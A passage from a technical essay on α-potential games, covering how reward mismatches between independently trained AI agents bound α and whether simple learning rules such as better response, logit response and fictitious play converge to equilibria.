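Guo, Li and Zhang dropped the restriction to finite states and actions and the requirement that policies depend only on the current state. Their definition covers one-shot games, Markov games and games in continuous time. They also redefined α as any error that some Φ satisfies, whereas in the Markov paper it is the smallest achievable error. The difference matters little because every guarantee still holds with an upper bound in place of the smallest α.

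### Computing α

For a one-shot game, finding α is a convex optimisation problem. We choose the value of Φ at each joint action and a number y, making y as small as possible while keeping every error between −y and y. These conditions are linear, so standard software can solve the problem if the game is small. With ten players and five actions each, there are about 195 million pairs of joint actions to compare.

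A variant also lets the program rescale each player's rewards. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan and colleagues require every scaling factor to be at least 1, since otherwise the program could reduce α to zero by shrinking all the rewards to zero. For the two vehicles with unequal sensitivity to crowding, multiplying vehicle 2's rewards by 5/3 reduces α from 1/2 to zero. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise rescales rewards to tighten its guarantee for vehicles that affect each other unequally.

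Computing α is harder for Markov games because there are infinitely many policies to compare. Guo and colleagues restrict the search to functions Φ that are the long-run value of some common reward φ(s, a). This leaves one unknown for each state and joint action, but there is still a constraint for every state, player, pair of that player's policies and combination of the other players' policies. With finitely many unknowns and infinitely many linear constraints, the problem is a semi-infinite linear program. Its solution gives an upper bound on α, since a function outside the restricted class might give a smaller value. In a three-player example, this computed bound grew much more slowly with γ than the bound from their general formula.

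All these programs need every player's rewards in one place, and competing developers are unlikely to share theirs. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* proposes a method for games with continuous actions in which each player evaluates only its own reward. A coordinator sends out a short list of deviations, each player checks how well a candidate Φ fits its own gains on that list, and neighbouring players exchange the parameters of their candidates. If Φ has d adjustable parameters, some list of d + 1 deviations is enough to determine the smallest achievable error. But finding that list requires a difficult global search, and the paper's faster search method has no guarantee. The players must also report their errors honestly.

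### When α is as large as the stakes

Every finite game is an α-potential game for some α, so Chen and Zhang call the structure universal and say that it bypasses the computational hardness of finding equilibria in general games. Taken at face value, this claim would make the second premise of the hopeful argument true of any set of AI systems.

But the claim is easy to satisfy. If Φ is zero everywhere, it doesn't change under any deviation, so its error is the size of the mover's gain or loss, which has a maximum in a finite game. The α of a game therefore cannot exceed the largest gain any player could make by deviating unilaterally. Guo and colleagues use the zero function in the same way to show that α is finite for Markov games. It is harder to show that some function achieves the smallest error, which takes a proof because there are infinitely many policies.

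Matching pennies shows that being an α-potential game can mean little. Its cycle sum is 8, so α = 2, and a constant Φ achieves this. Every joint action is then a peak of Φ, so the theorem guarantees that every joint action is a 2-Nash equilibrium. But no player in matching pennies can ever gain more than 2 by switching actions, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any joint action.

So α means something only in comparison with the gains at stake:

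| Game | α | Largest gain from a unilateral deviation | α as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical vehicles | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| Vehicles with unequal sensitivity to crowding | 1/2 | 6 | 8% |
| Example from *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Auction with bids of 1, 2 or 3 | 4/3 | 3 | 44% |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The auction has a smaller α than the example above it, but a weaker guarantee relative to what its players can gain. So a reported α is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an α of 1 is useless in a one-shot game but would be a strong result in a Markov game with γ = 0.99, where long-run values can reach 100. Under the looser bound of ε + 2α, the guarantee for the one-shot game excludes nothing once α reaches 1/2.

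The same comparison also addresses the claim about computational hardness. In general games, it is hard to find an equilibrium with a small ε. A large α guarantees only equilibria with a large ε, which were never hard to find. Chen and Zhang are more careful in their formal statement than in their introduction, since they specify there that any finite game qualifies for a sufficiently large α.

### The number of players and their differences

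A formula for α based on a game's general features would help when the game has too many players for the programs above. When actions are numbers and rewards are smooth, an exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of players i and j, j's action changes i's marginal reward by as much as i's action changes j's. This condition is the four-cycle test applied to very small moves. Guo, Li and Zhang extended it to strategies in dynamic games and showed that α is at most 4 times the largest total asymmetry between any one player and all the others.

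The constant matters in practice. Guo, Li and Zhang (2025), in *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games*, give it as 2. Hao and Shi (2026), in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, also give 2, or 1 if the players' strategies may all be zero. For example, suppose each of the two unequal vehicles chooses its probability of taking the autobahn. The asymmetry is 5 − 3 = 2, so the three bounds are 8, 4 and 2, while the true α is 1/2. The bound of 8 exceeds the largest possible gain, 6, so it guarantees nothing, even though the game is very close to an exact potential game. A large analytical bound is therefore weak evidence that α itself is large.

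Most of the recent results concern stochastic differential games, in which the state changes continuously and partly at random while the players steer it. The 2024 framework paper bounds α in terms of how much the players' cost functions differ and how strongly their states affect each other. If the players influence each other only through their costs, and those costs have a static potential, then α is zero for any number of players. If each of N players responds to the others only through population averages, then according to the paper α shrinks in proportion to 1/N, even when the players differ.

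Large numbers of players don't always have this effect. In *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026) let N go to infinity and show that an error can remain in the limit. Its size depends on the asymmetry between how an individual's circumstances and the population's behaviour enter the costs. The error disappears only if the cost functions satisfy the symmetry condition that earlier work used to define potential games with infinitely many players.

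A simple traffic example shows how the error can persist. Each of N drivers either takes a road or stays at home, which gives 0. On the road, a driver loses an amount equal to its sensitivity times the share of all drivers who are there. Half the drivers have sensitivity 5 and half have sensitivity 3. For any two drivers, the four-cycle sum is at most 2/N, which vanishes as N grows. But now let all the sensitive drivers join the road one by one, then all the others, and then let the two groups leave in the same order. The gains around this long cycle sum to N/2 over 2N moves, an average of 1/4 whatever N is. So α is at least 1/4 with ten drivers or ten million, and each driver still has up to 5 at stake. (Rescaling the rewards would repair this case, because the drivers differ only in sensitivity.)

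Even where α shrinks with N, the gains available to each player may shrink too. Guo and colleagues derived a bound on α for Markov congestion games, in which the combined use of each resource influences the next state. The bound grows with the number of states, the number of resources and the strength of that influence, and it contains a factor of 1/N. But their model also gives each player 1/N of the total demand and scales its reward accordingly, so the available gains fall just as fast and the bound is no smaller relative to them.

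Other papers extend the estimates to more kinds of game. The 2025 paper on the BSDE approach covers games in which players' actions also affect how random the state is, which the 2024 method could not handle. Hao and Shi study games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and their bound depends on the model's coefficients and the largest actions players may take. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) bounds α for a related class using a constant that depends only on how the players interact, and α is zero when that constant is zero.

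Many of these estimates assume open-loop strategies, in which a player commits to a plan that can respond to the random noise but not to the other players' actions. AI agents that watch a shared queue and adjust their bids use closed-loop strategies, which respond to the current state and so to the other agents' past actions. In the 2025 paper, α shrinks at different rates for the two kinds of strategy when players interact through population averages. A small α for open-loop agents does not guarantee a small α for closed-loop agents.

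## From reward mismatch to α

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that closeness to a common reward keeps α small. For one-shot games, the proof takes only a few lines. Write each player's reward as a common reward r plus an error ξᵢ:

uᵢ(a) = r(a) + ξᵢ(a), with |ξᵢ(a)| ≤ κ for every player i and every joint action a.

An "error" here need not be a mistake. It can be a taste, a commercial interest or a flaw in training, and the algebra is the same. Now use r as the potential function. When player i alone changes its action, its gain is the change in r plus the change in its own error. The error lies between −κ and κ before and after the move, so it changes by at most 2κ, and therefore

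α ≤ 2κ.

The bound holds for any number of players and any common reward.

In a Markov game the errors add up over time. Let R(s, π) be the expected discounted sum of the common reward when play starts in state s under the joint policy π. Player i's long-run value is then

Vᵢ(s, π) = R(s, π) + E[ ξ⁰ᵢ + γξ¹ᵢ + γ²ξ²ᵢ + … ],

where ξᵏᵢ is its error at step k. The accumulated error is at most κ + γκ + γ²κ + … = κ/(1 − γ) in size. With R as the potential function, a change of policy by player i can move this accumulated error from one end of its range to the other at most, so

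α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ).

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Long-run values then lie between 0 and 100, and α is at most 2. A mismatch of 1% of the reward range therefore gives an α of at most 2% of the value range, and this percentage is the same for every γ. With an α of 2, a player can gain up to 0.02 at every step by deviating from a peak of R.

### Perturbed Markov team games

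Guo and colleagues call games of this form perturbed Markov team games. Besides the limit κ on the errors, they assume finitely many players, states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state. (Whether the errors of real systems obey such a limit is an empirical question.) They put no condition on how the state changes. Their result is

α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)²,

which is larger than the bound above by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Their proof goes one step at a time. It allows for an error of 2κ in the immediate reward and a further error from the change in the next state, and then lets both recur at every later step. But the proof ends by showing that a player's long-run value is never more than κ/(1 − γ) away from R. Applying this fact once before the deviation and once after it gives the tighter bound directly.

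The difference decides whether the result is of any use over long horizons. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, points out that when every step's payoff lies between 0 and 1, a constant potential function already achieves α = 1/(1 − γ). A bound above that level tells us nothing. For κ = 0.01:

| γ | Level that a constant Φ achieves | Bound of Guo and colleagues | Tighter bound |
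|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |

The published bound is informative only if κ is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The tighter bound is informative whenever κ is below 1/2.

Guo and colleagues illustrate their result with a vote. Sixteen players each approve or disapprove a project, and everyone receives 1 if at least half of them approve. Excitement about the project is high or low depending on how many players approved in the previous round. Each player also gets a bonus for approving when excitement is high or disapproving when it is low, and a small penalty whenever they approve. The bonuses and penalties differ between players. With γ = 0.99, the players learned policies under which almost all of them approve when excitement is high, and at least half approve when it is low, which makes it high again.

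The paper gives κ = 0.1 for this game, but in this game κ only sets the scale of the bonuses and costs. The largest bonus is 10κ = 1, as much as the project itself is worth to a player. Choosing a different common reward cannot bring the reward bias bound below about 0.55. When excitement is low, the first player gets 1 for disapproving while the last loses about 0.11 for approving, and the bound is at least half of that 1.11 difference. The game therefore tests a much larger mismatch than 0.1. Even with κ = 0.1, the published formula would allow an α of 2,000, although no player's long-run value can exceed 200.

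### A game that reaches the bound

The factor of 2 in the one-shot bound cannot be improved. For example, suppose two players in a coordination game each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With errors of 0.1, player 1 gets 0.1 more when they match and 0.1 less when they don't, and player 2 gets the reverse.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1.1, 0.9 | −0.1, 0.1 |
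| Player 1: B | −0.1, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.9 |

The two rewards differ by 0.2 in every cell, so no common reward gives a κ below 0.1. Starting with both players at A, the gains around the four-cycle are −1.2, +0.8, −1.2 and +0.8. They sum to −0.8, so α is 0.8/4 = 0.2, which is exactly 2κ. If the players repeat this game forever, every gain, and therefore α, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the Markov bound is also the best possible in general.

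Both players in this game still want to match, and both ways of matching are still exact equilibria, because a unilateral deviation changes the common reward by 1, while the errors can change the deviating player's gain by at most 0.2.

This gives a simple margin rule: if a deviation changes the common reward by more than 2κ, the mover's gain has the same sign as that change. In a Markov game, the change in R has to exceed 2κ/(1 − γ). Two consequences follow for one-shot games:

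- If every unilateral deviation from some joint action lowers r by more than 2κ, that joint action is an exact equilibrium, whatever the errors are.
- If every unilateral deviation in the whole game changes r by more than 2κ, then r is an ordinal potential, and players who improve one at a time always stop.

The theorem about peaks of Φ promises only an α-Nash equilibrium. Where the common reward has sharp peaks, the margin rule promises more.

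### When the common reward is indifferent

Now suppose the errors are the same, but the common reward does not depend on what the agents do. Two agents each choose between two identical machines. Agent 1 gets 0.1 more for sharing a machine with agent 2, whose cached data it can reuse, and 0.1 less for running alone. Sharing interferes with agent 2's work, so its errors have the opposite signs. Only the errors distinguish the joint actions, and they form a game of matching pennies. Agent 2 gains 0.2 by moving away, agent 1 gains 0.2 by following, and the cycle repeats forever.

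Here κ is 0.1 and α is 0.2, just as in the coordination game, where the players settle at once. The guarantee still holds: every joint action is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium, so neither agent ever has much to gain by moving. But the agents never stop moving, and they still wouldn't if κ were 0.0001 and each move gained only 0.0002. If each migration also does harm that neither reward includes, such as adding network traffic, that harm does not depend on κ.

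In games with many players or actions, the errors can also matter outside such flat regions. An improving move can lower the common reward by almost 2κ, and these losses can add up over many moves. With κ = 0.01, fifty moves that each benefit the mover could lower it by nearly 1.

### Errors that leave α at zero

The bound α ≤ 2κ treats all errors alike, but some have no effect on α at all, like the passenger's taste for the sea or the bonus of 1,000 that depended only on the other vehicle's road. To see which ones matter in a one-shot game, split player i's error into three parts:

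ξᵢ(a) = fᵢ(aᵢ) + gᵢ(a₋ᵢ) + hᵢ(a).

The first part depends only on the player's own action, the second only on the others' actions, and hᵢ is whatever remains. Now add every player's own-action part to the potential function:

Φ(a) = r(a) + f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) + … + f_N(a_N).

When player i deviates alone, Φ changes by the change in r plus the change in fᵢ. The player's gain is that same amount plus the change in hᵢ, because gᵢ is nonstrategic in the sense of Candogan and colleagues and so does not change. Therefore α is at most twice the largest absolute value of any hᵢ, however large the other parts are.

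Developers of language models routinely add an own-action term. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they penalise a model for drifting away from a trusted reference policy, and they measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Chen and Zhang study games in which each player maximises

E[ rᵢ(x, a) ] − (1/η) · KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢʳᵉᶠ),

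where x is a context that the players observe but cannot influence, πᵢʳᵉᶠ is player i's own reference policy, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The penalty can be large. If the reference policy takes some action once in a million times, a player that always takes it pays 13.8/η. But the penalty depends only on the player's own policy. Subtract all the players' penalties from Φ, and when player i deviates, the same penalty term changes in Φ and in its objective. The difference between the two is what it was before, so α is unchanged, even if the players have entirely different reference policies. The peaks of Φ do move, and the equilibrium guarantee now concerns rewards after the penalty.

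An error is "harmless" here only in the sense that a common function still exists, though that function may no longer be the common reward. For example, 100 coding agents might work on one repository, with a common reward equal to the share of agents that run the full test suite before they commit. Each agent also has an error of +0.01 for skipping the tests and −0.01 for running them. Skipping lowers the common reward by 0.01 and raises the agent's error by 0.02, so every agent gains 0.01 by skipping, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is that nobody tests, and the common reward is 0 instead of 1, even though κ is only 0.01 and α is exactly zero. The common function that the agents climb is the sum of the common reward and all 100 errors, which is 0 when everyone tests and 1 when nobody does.

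### The same goal on two scales

So a large κ can go with an α of zero. A large α, in turn, can go with perfect agreement. Return to the coordination game, this time without errors, and suppose that player 1 receives 1 for a match while player 2 receives 10. The players have the same goal and measure it in different units. Around the four-cycle:

| Move | Mover's gain |
|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to B | −1 |
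| Player 2 switches to B | +10 |
| Player 1 returns to A | −1 |
| Player 2 returns to A | +10 |

The gains sum to 18, so α = 18/4 = 4.5. That is 45% of the largest gain in the game, slightly worse than the share in the auction for a computing slot, where the bidders are rivals. But any move that benefits one of these players also benefits the other, and they settle on a match as soon as either adjusts. If we divide player 2's rewards by 10, α falls to zero.

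The game that reached the bound of 2κ is another case of this. Apart from constants, player 1's reward there is 1.2 for a match and player 2's is 0.8. The "errors" only made the rewards differ in scale, so rescaling reduces α from 0.2 to 0. Rescaling cannot do this for the two agents on identical machines, because their preferences are opposite and multiplying a reward by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference. An α of 0.2 can therefore mean either complete agreement or complete conflict.

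Anyone using α to measure compatibility should therefore first find the scaling that minimizes it. The minimum value depends on asymmetric interaction, for which κ gives only an upper bound.

### Errors once actions change a shared state

In a one-shot game, an error in a player's reward that depends only on that player's own action is harmless, because nobody else can influence it. This does not hold in a Markov game, where a player's policy responds to the state. Other players who change the state also change which actions that player takes, and therefore how much of the error it collects.

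Suppose the cluster is either busy or quiet, and agent 2's bids alone determine its state at the next step. Agent 1's reward has an error of +0.01 when it bids high and −0.01 when it bids low. Agent 2's reward has no error, and the common reward is constant. Within either state, α is zero. But let γ = 0.99, let the cluster start quiet, and suppose agent 1 switches from always bidding low to bidding high whenever the cluster is busy. The switch gains agent 1 nothing if agent 2 keeps the cluster quiet, but if agent 2 keeps it busy from the next step on, the switch gains 0.02 at every step after the first, which is worth 1.98 in long-run value.

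Agent 2's policy therefore changes agent 1's gain by 1.98, while agent 1's policy never changes agent 2's gain. The four-cycle sums to 1.98, so α is at least 1.98/4, or about 0.5. The bound of 2 still holds, but the size of an own-action error now matters. If the taste were a hundred times stronger, α would be at least 49.5, but in a one-shot game it would still be zero. An error that depends only on the others' actions has the same effect, as we saw with the terms dᵢ.

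*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) contains a well-known type of game with this problem, in which two players face a prisoner's dilemma over many steps with the same rewards in every state. A single step has an exact potential, but the whole game does not, because the gains around a closed path of policy changes do not sum to zero. The vote that Guo and colleagues studied has the same structure. Each player's error depends only on the excitement and its own vote, so the game has an exact potential within each state, and any positive α must come from the votes' effect on later excitement.

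Conversely, *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that a Markov game can have an exact potential overall even if the game in some state has none, because later rewards can cancel an earlier conflict. For example, suppose two players play matching pennies, and in the next state the loser recovers the loss and the winner gives back the win, adjusted for discounting. Their choices in matching pennies then have no effect on either player's total reward.

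In Markov games, KL penalties can change α for the same reason as other own-action terms: a player incurs the penalty in each state it visits, and the other players influence which states those are. Guo and colleagues prove that a related term, a reward for randomness in the players' policies, leaves α unchanged. They give every player the sum of all players' randomness terms, which makes the term part of the common reward. This is convenient for analysing an algorithm, but separate developers are unlikely to reward their systems for how randomly a competitor's system behaves.

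A private bonus for progress can be harmless even when actions change the state. Developers often add such bonuses to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a coding agent for getting closer to a working program. Suppose developer i assigns progress Ψᵢ(s) to state s and gives a bonus of γΨᵢ(s′) − Ψᵢ(s) for moving from s to s′. The discounted bonuses then cancel from one step to the next, and when play goes on forever, only −Ψᵢ of the starting state is left, which no policy can change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that each agent can therefore have its own Ψᵢ without changing the equilibria. Since every long-run gain stays the same, so does α. This requires Ψᵢ to depend only on the state. Rewarding one agent for another's success can change the equilibria, because that success usually depends on what both of them do. For example, if each player in the prisoner's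 dilemma receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

Own-action errors become harmless again if the players are no longer linked through the state. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Markov game has an exact potential if each state's game has one and the players' actions do not affect the transitions. The proof in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* removes the link differently, by giving each player a separate state that only that player's actions change. The link also disappears when players commit to their actions in advance, since those actions no longer respond to the state; in the linear-quadratic games of *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026), penalties on a player's own actions then do not contribute to α.

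Real systems that share a cluster or a market will rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, but they may come close. Etesami measures the link between actions and states, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the largest shift in the probabilities of the next state that one player can cause by changing its action. For congestion games in which each resource has its own state, such as the length of the queue at a machine, the paper proves that the approximation error goes to zero as the influence of use on those states goes to zero. One agent among thousands on a large cluster barely changes the queue, so its private preferences have correspondingly little effect on α. But when two agents bid for a single machine, each largely determines the other's queue, and the one-shot exemptions are of little help.

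## Simple learning rules in one-shot games

A small α guarantees that nearly stable joint actions exist. The third premise of the hopeful argument is that systems learning independently will reach one of them. This is a substantial claim even when the same players repeat a one-shot game and each considers only the current round's reward.

### Why the game needs structure

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on its own rewards and on everybody's current behaviour, but not on the other players' rewards. Competing developers who train their systems separately can hardly use any other kind. The paper considers smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and respond only to the current state. It proves that no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches Nash equilibrium in every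 game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. The theorem doesn't assume that players pursue their own interests, so the obstacle is missing information about other players' rewards rather than selfishness.

One version of the proof uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. With equal stakes, the only equilibrium is for everyone to randomise 50–50. If player 3's stakes change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability changes, because it has to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 50–50. But player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's rewards, so the same rule has to work for all these games. When the other two play 50–50, the rule must leave player 1 where it is at any probability near one half, since each of these is the equilibrium for some value of player 3's stakes. So if player 1 alone drifts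 from equilibrium, its rule does not correct the drift. The same is true of the other two players, and without any such correction the equilibrium cannot be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be certain of eventually reaching a pure equilibrium, if one exists. The result doesn't guarantee that this search will be quick.

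The other way to get convergence is to restrict the games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player potential games among the families where uncoupled rules converge, and explain that belonging to such a family gives each player information about the others' rewards. Without that structure, even natural rules often fail to converge. Karelas (2026) notes in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that best responses frequently cycle forever in two-player games with random rewards.

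### Better response

In better response, one randomly chosen player at a time switches to an action that raises its reward, if it has one. In best response, the player switches to the action that raises its reward most. In an exact potential game, the potential Φ rises with every switch, and play stops at a pure equilibrium.

Candogan and colleagues proved in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that, in a finite game at distance α from an exact potential game with potential function Φ, play eventually reaches the set of αh-Nash equilibria and stays there, where h is the number of joint actions. If play never stops, it keeps returning to the same joint actions, so any move among them is part of a loop of at most h moves. Φ returns to its starting value at the end of the loop, and each mover's gain exceeds the change in Φ by at most α, so the gains around the loop sum to at most αh. Since none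 of the gains is negative, each is at most αh.

Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions. With α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a 10.24-Nash equilibrium. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every joint action is a 10.24-Nash equilibrium, so the guarantee rules out none of them. It can rule out a joint action only when α is below 1/1,024.

A better proof could not remove this weakness entirely. Suppose two players have 50 actions each and better response leads them round a loop of 100 moves. Player 1 moves from action 1 to action 2, player 2 does the same, player 1 moves to action 3, and so on until both are back at action 1. Suppose also that one of these moves gains the player who makes it 1, while the other 99 gain almost nothing. We can choose the rewards off the loop so that players always return to it, α is about 0.01 and each player's rewards span a range of about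 1. Once per lap, one player can then gain nearly the full range of its rewards by switching actions, although α is only about 1% of that range.

The average gain per move cannot stay above α in the long run, however large h is. This is because the movers' gains over T moves sum to at most αT plus the total rise in Φ, and Φ is bounded.

Players can also avoid the factor h by ignoring small gains. If they move only for a gain of more than 2α, every move raises Φ by more than α, so they must eventually stop at a 2α-Nash equilibrium. With N players and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can vary by at most N(1 + α), because N moves can turn any joint action into any other. The five agents with α = 0.01 would therefore stop within about 500 moves, at a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. This rule requires every developer to know an upper bound on α, such as 2κ, and to build the threshold into its system.

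### A tiny error that starts a cycle

An example from Candogan and colleagues shows why the distance to an *exact* potential game matters. Let θ be a small positive number, such as 0.001.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If both players start at A, player 1 gains 1 by switching to B, and player 2 then gains 2 by following. Player 1 would now lose θ by going back to A, so play stops with both at B, and it ends there from any other starting point too. If θ is replaced with −θ, player 1 instead gains θ by going back to A, and player 2 gains 1 by following, which returns both to where they started. Each move improves the moving player's reward, so better response never stops. Changing a single reward by 0.002 has turned certain convergence into an endless cycle in which player 2 can gain 2 once per lap.

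The original game has an ordinal potential Φ, which equals 3 when both players play B, 2 when only player 1 plays B, 1 when both play A, and 0 when only player 2 plays B. Φ rises exactly when the player who moves gains. But the gains around the four-cycle are 1, 2, −θ and 1, which sum to 4 − θ, so α is about 1, half of the largest gain in the game. Rescaling the players' payoffs cannot make the sum zero, because each player's own gains around the cycle have a positive sum (1 − θ for player 1 and 3 for player 2).

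An ordinal potential therefore offers little protection against reward errors. As with the margin rule, it is safe only if κ is less than half the smallest gain or loss in the game, which here is θ. Players near an exact potential game can also cycle forever, but their average gain per move is at most α, compared with about 1 in the altered game.

### Logit response

Logit response adds mistakes. The player whose turn it is chooses each action aᵢ with a probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ), where τ > 0 sets how often it picks something other than its best response. Play never stops, but in an exact potential game the long-run share of time at each joint action a has a simple formula:

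exp(Φ(a)/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all joint actions.

As τ shrinks, nearly all the time goes to the joint actions with the highest Φ. Better response can get stuck at a lower peak. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give a game with two pure equilibria, where Φ is 4 and 2, and two other joint actions, where it is 0 and −6. Better response stops at whichever equilibrium it reaches first. Logit response spends 87% of its time at the higher one when τ = 1, and 98% when τ = 0.5. (Whether the highest Φ is also the best outcome for anyone is a separate matter.)

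Candogan and colleagues show that, at distance α, each joint action's share of time differs from the formula's value by at most α(h − 1)/τ. Lowering τ concentrates play on the peaks of Φ but also raises this limit. For the five agents with τ = 0.1, keeping the limit below 0.1 requires an α of about 0.00001 or less. As τ goes to zero, the joint actions that keep a positive share of the time are 4αh-Nash equilibria.

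Logit response also depends on the scale of rewards. Multiplying a player's rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing that player's τ by 10. Rescaling rewards to turn a weighted potential game into an exact one therefore leaves the players' behavior unchanged only if each player's τ is rescaled by the same factor as its rewards.

Maddux and colleagues also study players who see their rewards with a bounded error in each joint action, which is the kind of error κ limits. Logit response still approaches the maximum of Φ if the error is small enough. But the loss term in their bound multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of players. For five agents with four actions each, this factor is on the order of 10¹¹ or more.

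### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, all players move in every round. Each player tracks how often each of the others has used each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. In an exact potential game, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria, possibly mixed ones.

The bound at distance α has no factor of h. Late in the process, one more round barely changes the frequencies, so the value of Φ at those frequencies changes by roughly the sum of the effects of the N players' separate moves. For each move, the change in Φ differs from the change in that player's own payoff by at most α. If some player could gain more than Nα, the sum is therefore positive and Φ rises. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the frequencies converge to a set where Φ is at least as high as at the Nα-Nash equilibrium with the lowest Φ.

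| Rule | What the result describes | Guarantee at distance α | ε for five agents, four actions, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | The joint action played | αh-Nash equilibrium | 10.24 |
| Logit response, as τ → 0 | Joint actions that keep a share of the time | 4αh-Nash equilibria | 40.96 |
| Fictitious play | Frequencies of past actions | Φ at least as high as at the worst Nα-Nash equilibrium | 0.05 |

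The last guarantee is weaker than its small number makes it look, because a high Φ doesn't make a set of frequencies an approximate equilibrium. The battle of the sexes has α = 0, and its worst equilibrium is a mixed one where Φ is 1.8. If both players choose O 80% of the time, Φ is 2.2, so these frequencies belong to the set, yet player 1 could gain 0.4 by always choosing O. A second theorem shows that the frequencies stay near a single equilibrium if the game has finitely many equilibria and α is below a threshold that depends on the game. The theorem gives no simple formula for this threshold.

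Small errors can also disrupt fictitious play in games that are far from any exact potential game. In a game with three actions, Candogan and colleagues lower some rewards by θ, and play that had converged instead oscillates without ever approaching the only equilibrium. With θ = 0.01, the players repeat one action until it makes up about 99% of their whole history, then switch to the next. Each phase lasts about 100 times as long as all the play before it, so an observer could easily mistake it for stability.

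Fictitious play requires each player to know what all the others have done. *Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* (Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin, 2021) relaxes this requirement by letting agents share their records with whichever neighbours they can currently reach. The same guarantee holds as long as information keeps flowing between all agents. The agents must also pass on their records faithfully, which is easier to arrange among robots with one owner than among rival bidders.

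### Updating at the same time

Better response and logit response both assume that players take turns, but nobody enforces turns between separate developers. Without them, agents can fail to coordinate even when α is zero, as with the two agents who switched between identical machines together and collided every time. Fictitious play doesn't prevent these collisions. If both agents start on machine A and break ties in favour of A, they alternate between the machines in step, and each agent's frequencies converge to 50–50. Those frequencies form a mixed equilibrium with an expected reward of 1 per round for each agent, but the agents collide in every round and always get 0.

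The same thing can happen with many agents. If 60 agents are on machine A and 40 are on machine B, every agent on A would do better on B. If all 60 move, B has 100 users, and every agent would then do better on A.

*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) shows that two players who best-respond at the same time typically end up in a cycle of length two when the potential Φ takes a random value at each joint action. With enough actions, play enters such a cycle within 16 rounds with a probability of at least 99%. This happens because simultaneous play consists of two separate sequences of alternating best responses. One contains player 1's action in one round, player 2's in the next, and so on, and the other contains the remaining actions. Each sequence raises Φ until it reaches an equilibrium. The two equilibria usually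 differ, so the players keep switching between two joint actions, each of which combines one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from the other.

In simulations with three and four players, simultaneous best response nearly always settled at an equilibrium, including when rewards were highly correlated but not identical. There is no proof of this, and random games lack the symmetry that makes the crowd on two machines move together. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a structured game in which many players make frequency proposals to their neighbours. The proposals always converge if players update one at a time, but they can cycle if everyone updates at once. For two players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues expect small random disturbances to break the cycle.

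### Steps that are too large

Many learning rules shift probabilities gradually instead of jumping to a best response, which makes simultaneous updating safer if the steps are small. Suppose the two agents on identical machines each choose A with the same probability x. An agent gets 2 if it uses a machine alone and 0 if both agents use the same one. After each round, both agents multiply the weight of each machine by exp(η × its expected reward), where η is the step size, and rescale the weights into probabilities. Near x = 1/2, each update multiplies the distance from 1/2 by about 1 − η, so the distance shrinks if η is below 2. If η is 4, the agents overshoot, and x eventually alternates between about 0.98 and 0.02, so they choose the same machine about 96% of the time.

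This cycle occurs only if the agents start alike. Any small difference between them grows by about a third each round, until they end up on different machines. But two agents built on the same model might well start alike.

The behaviour can be more complicated when the machines are unequal. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proved that exponential updates of this kind can lead to cycles or even chaos with only two agents and two actions. It also proved that a similar rule, which multiplies each weight by a linear function of the cost instead of an exponential one, converges to exact equilibria in all congestion games. So an exact potential and the general type of learning rule are not enough to determine whether learning converges.

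### How long convergence can take

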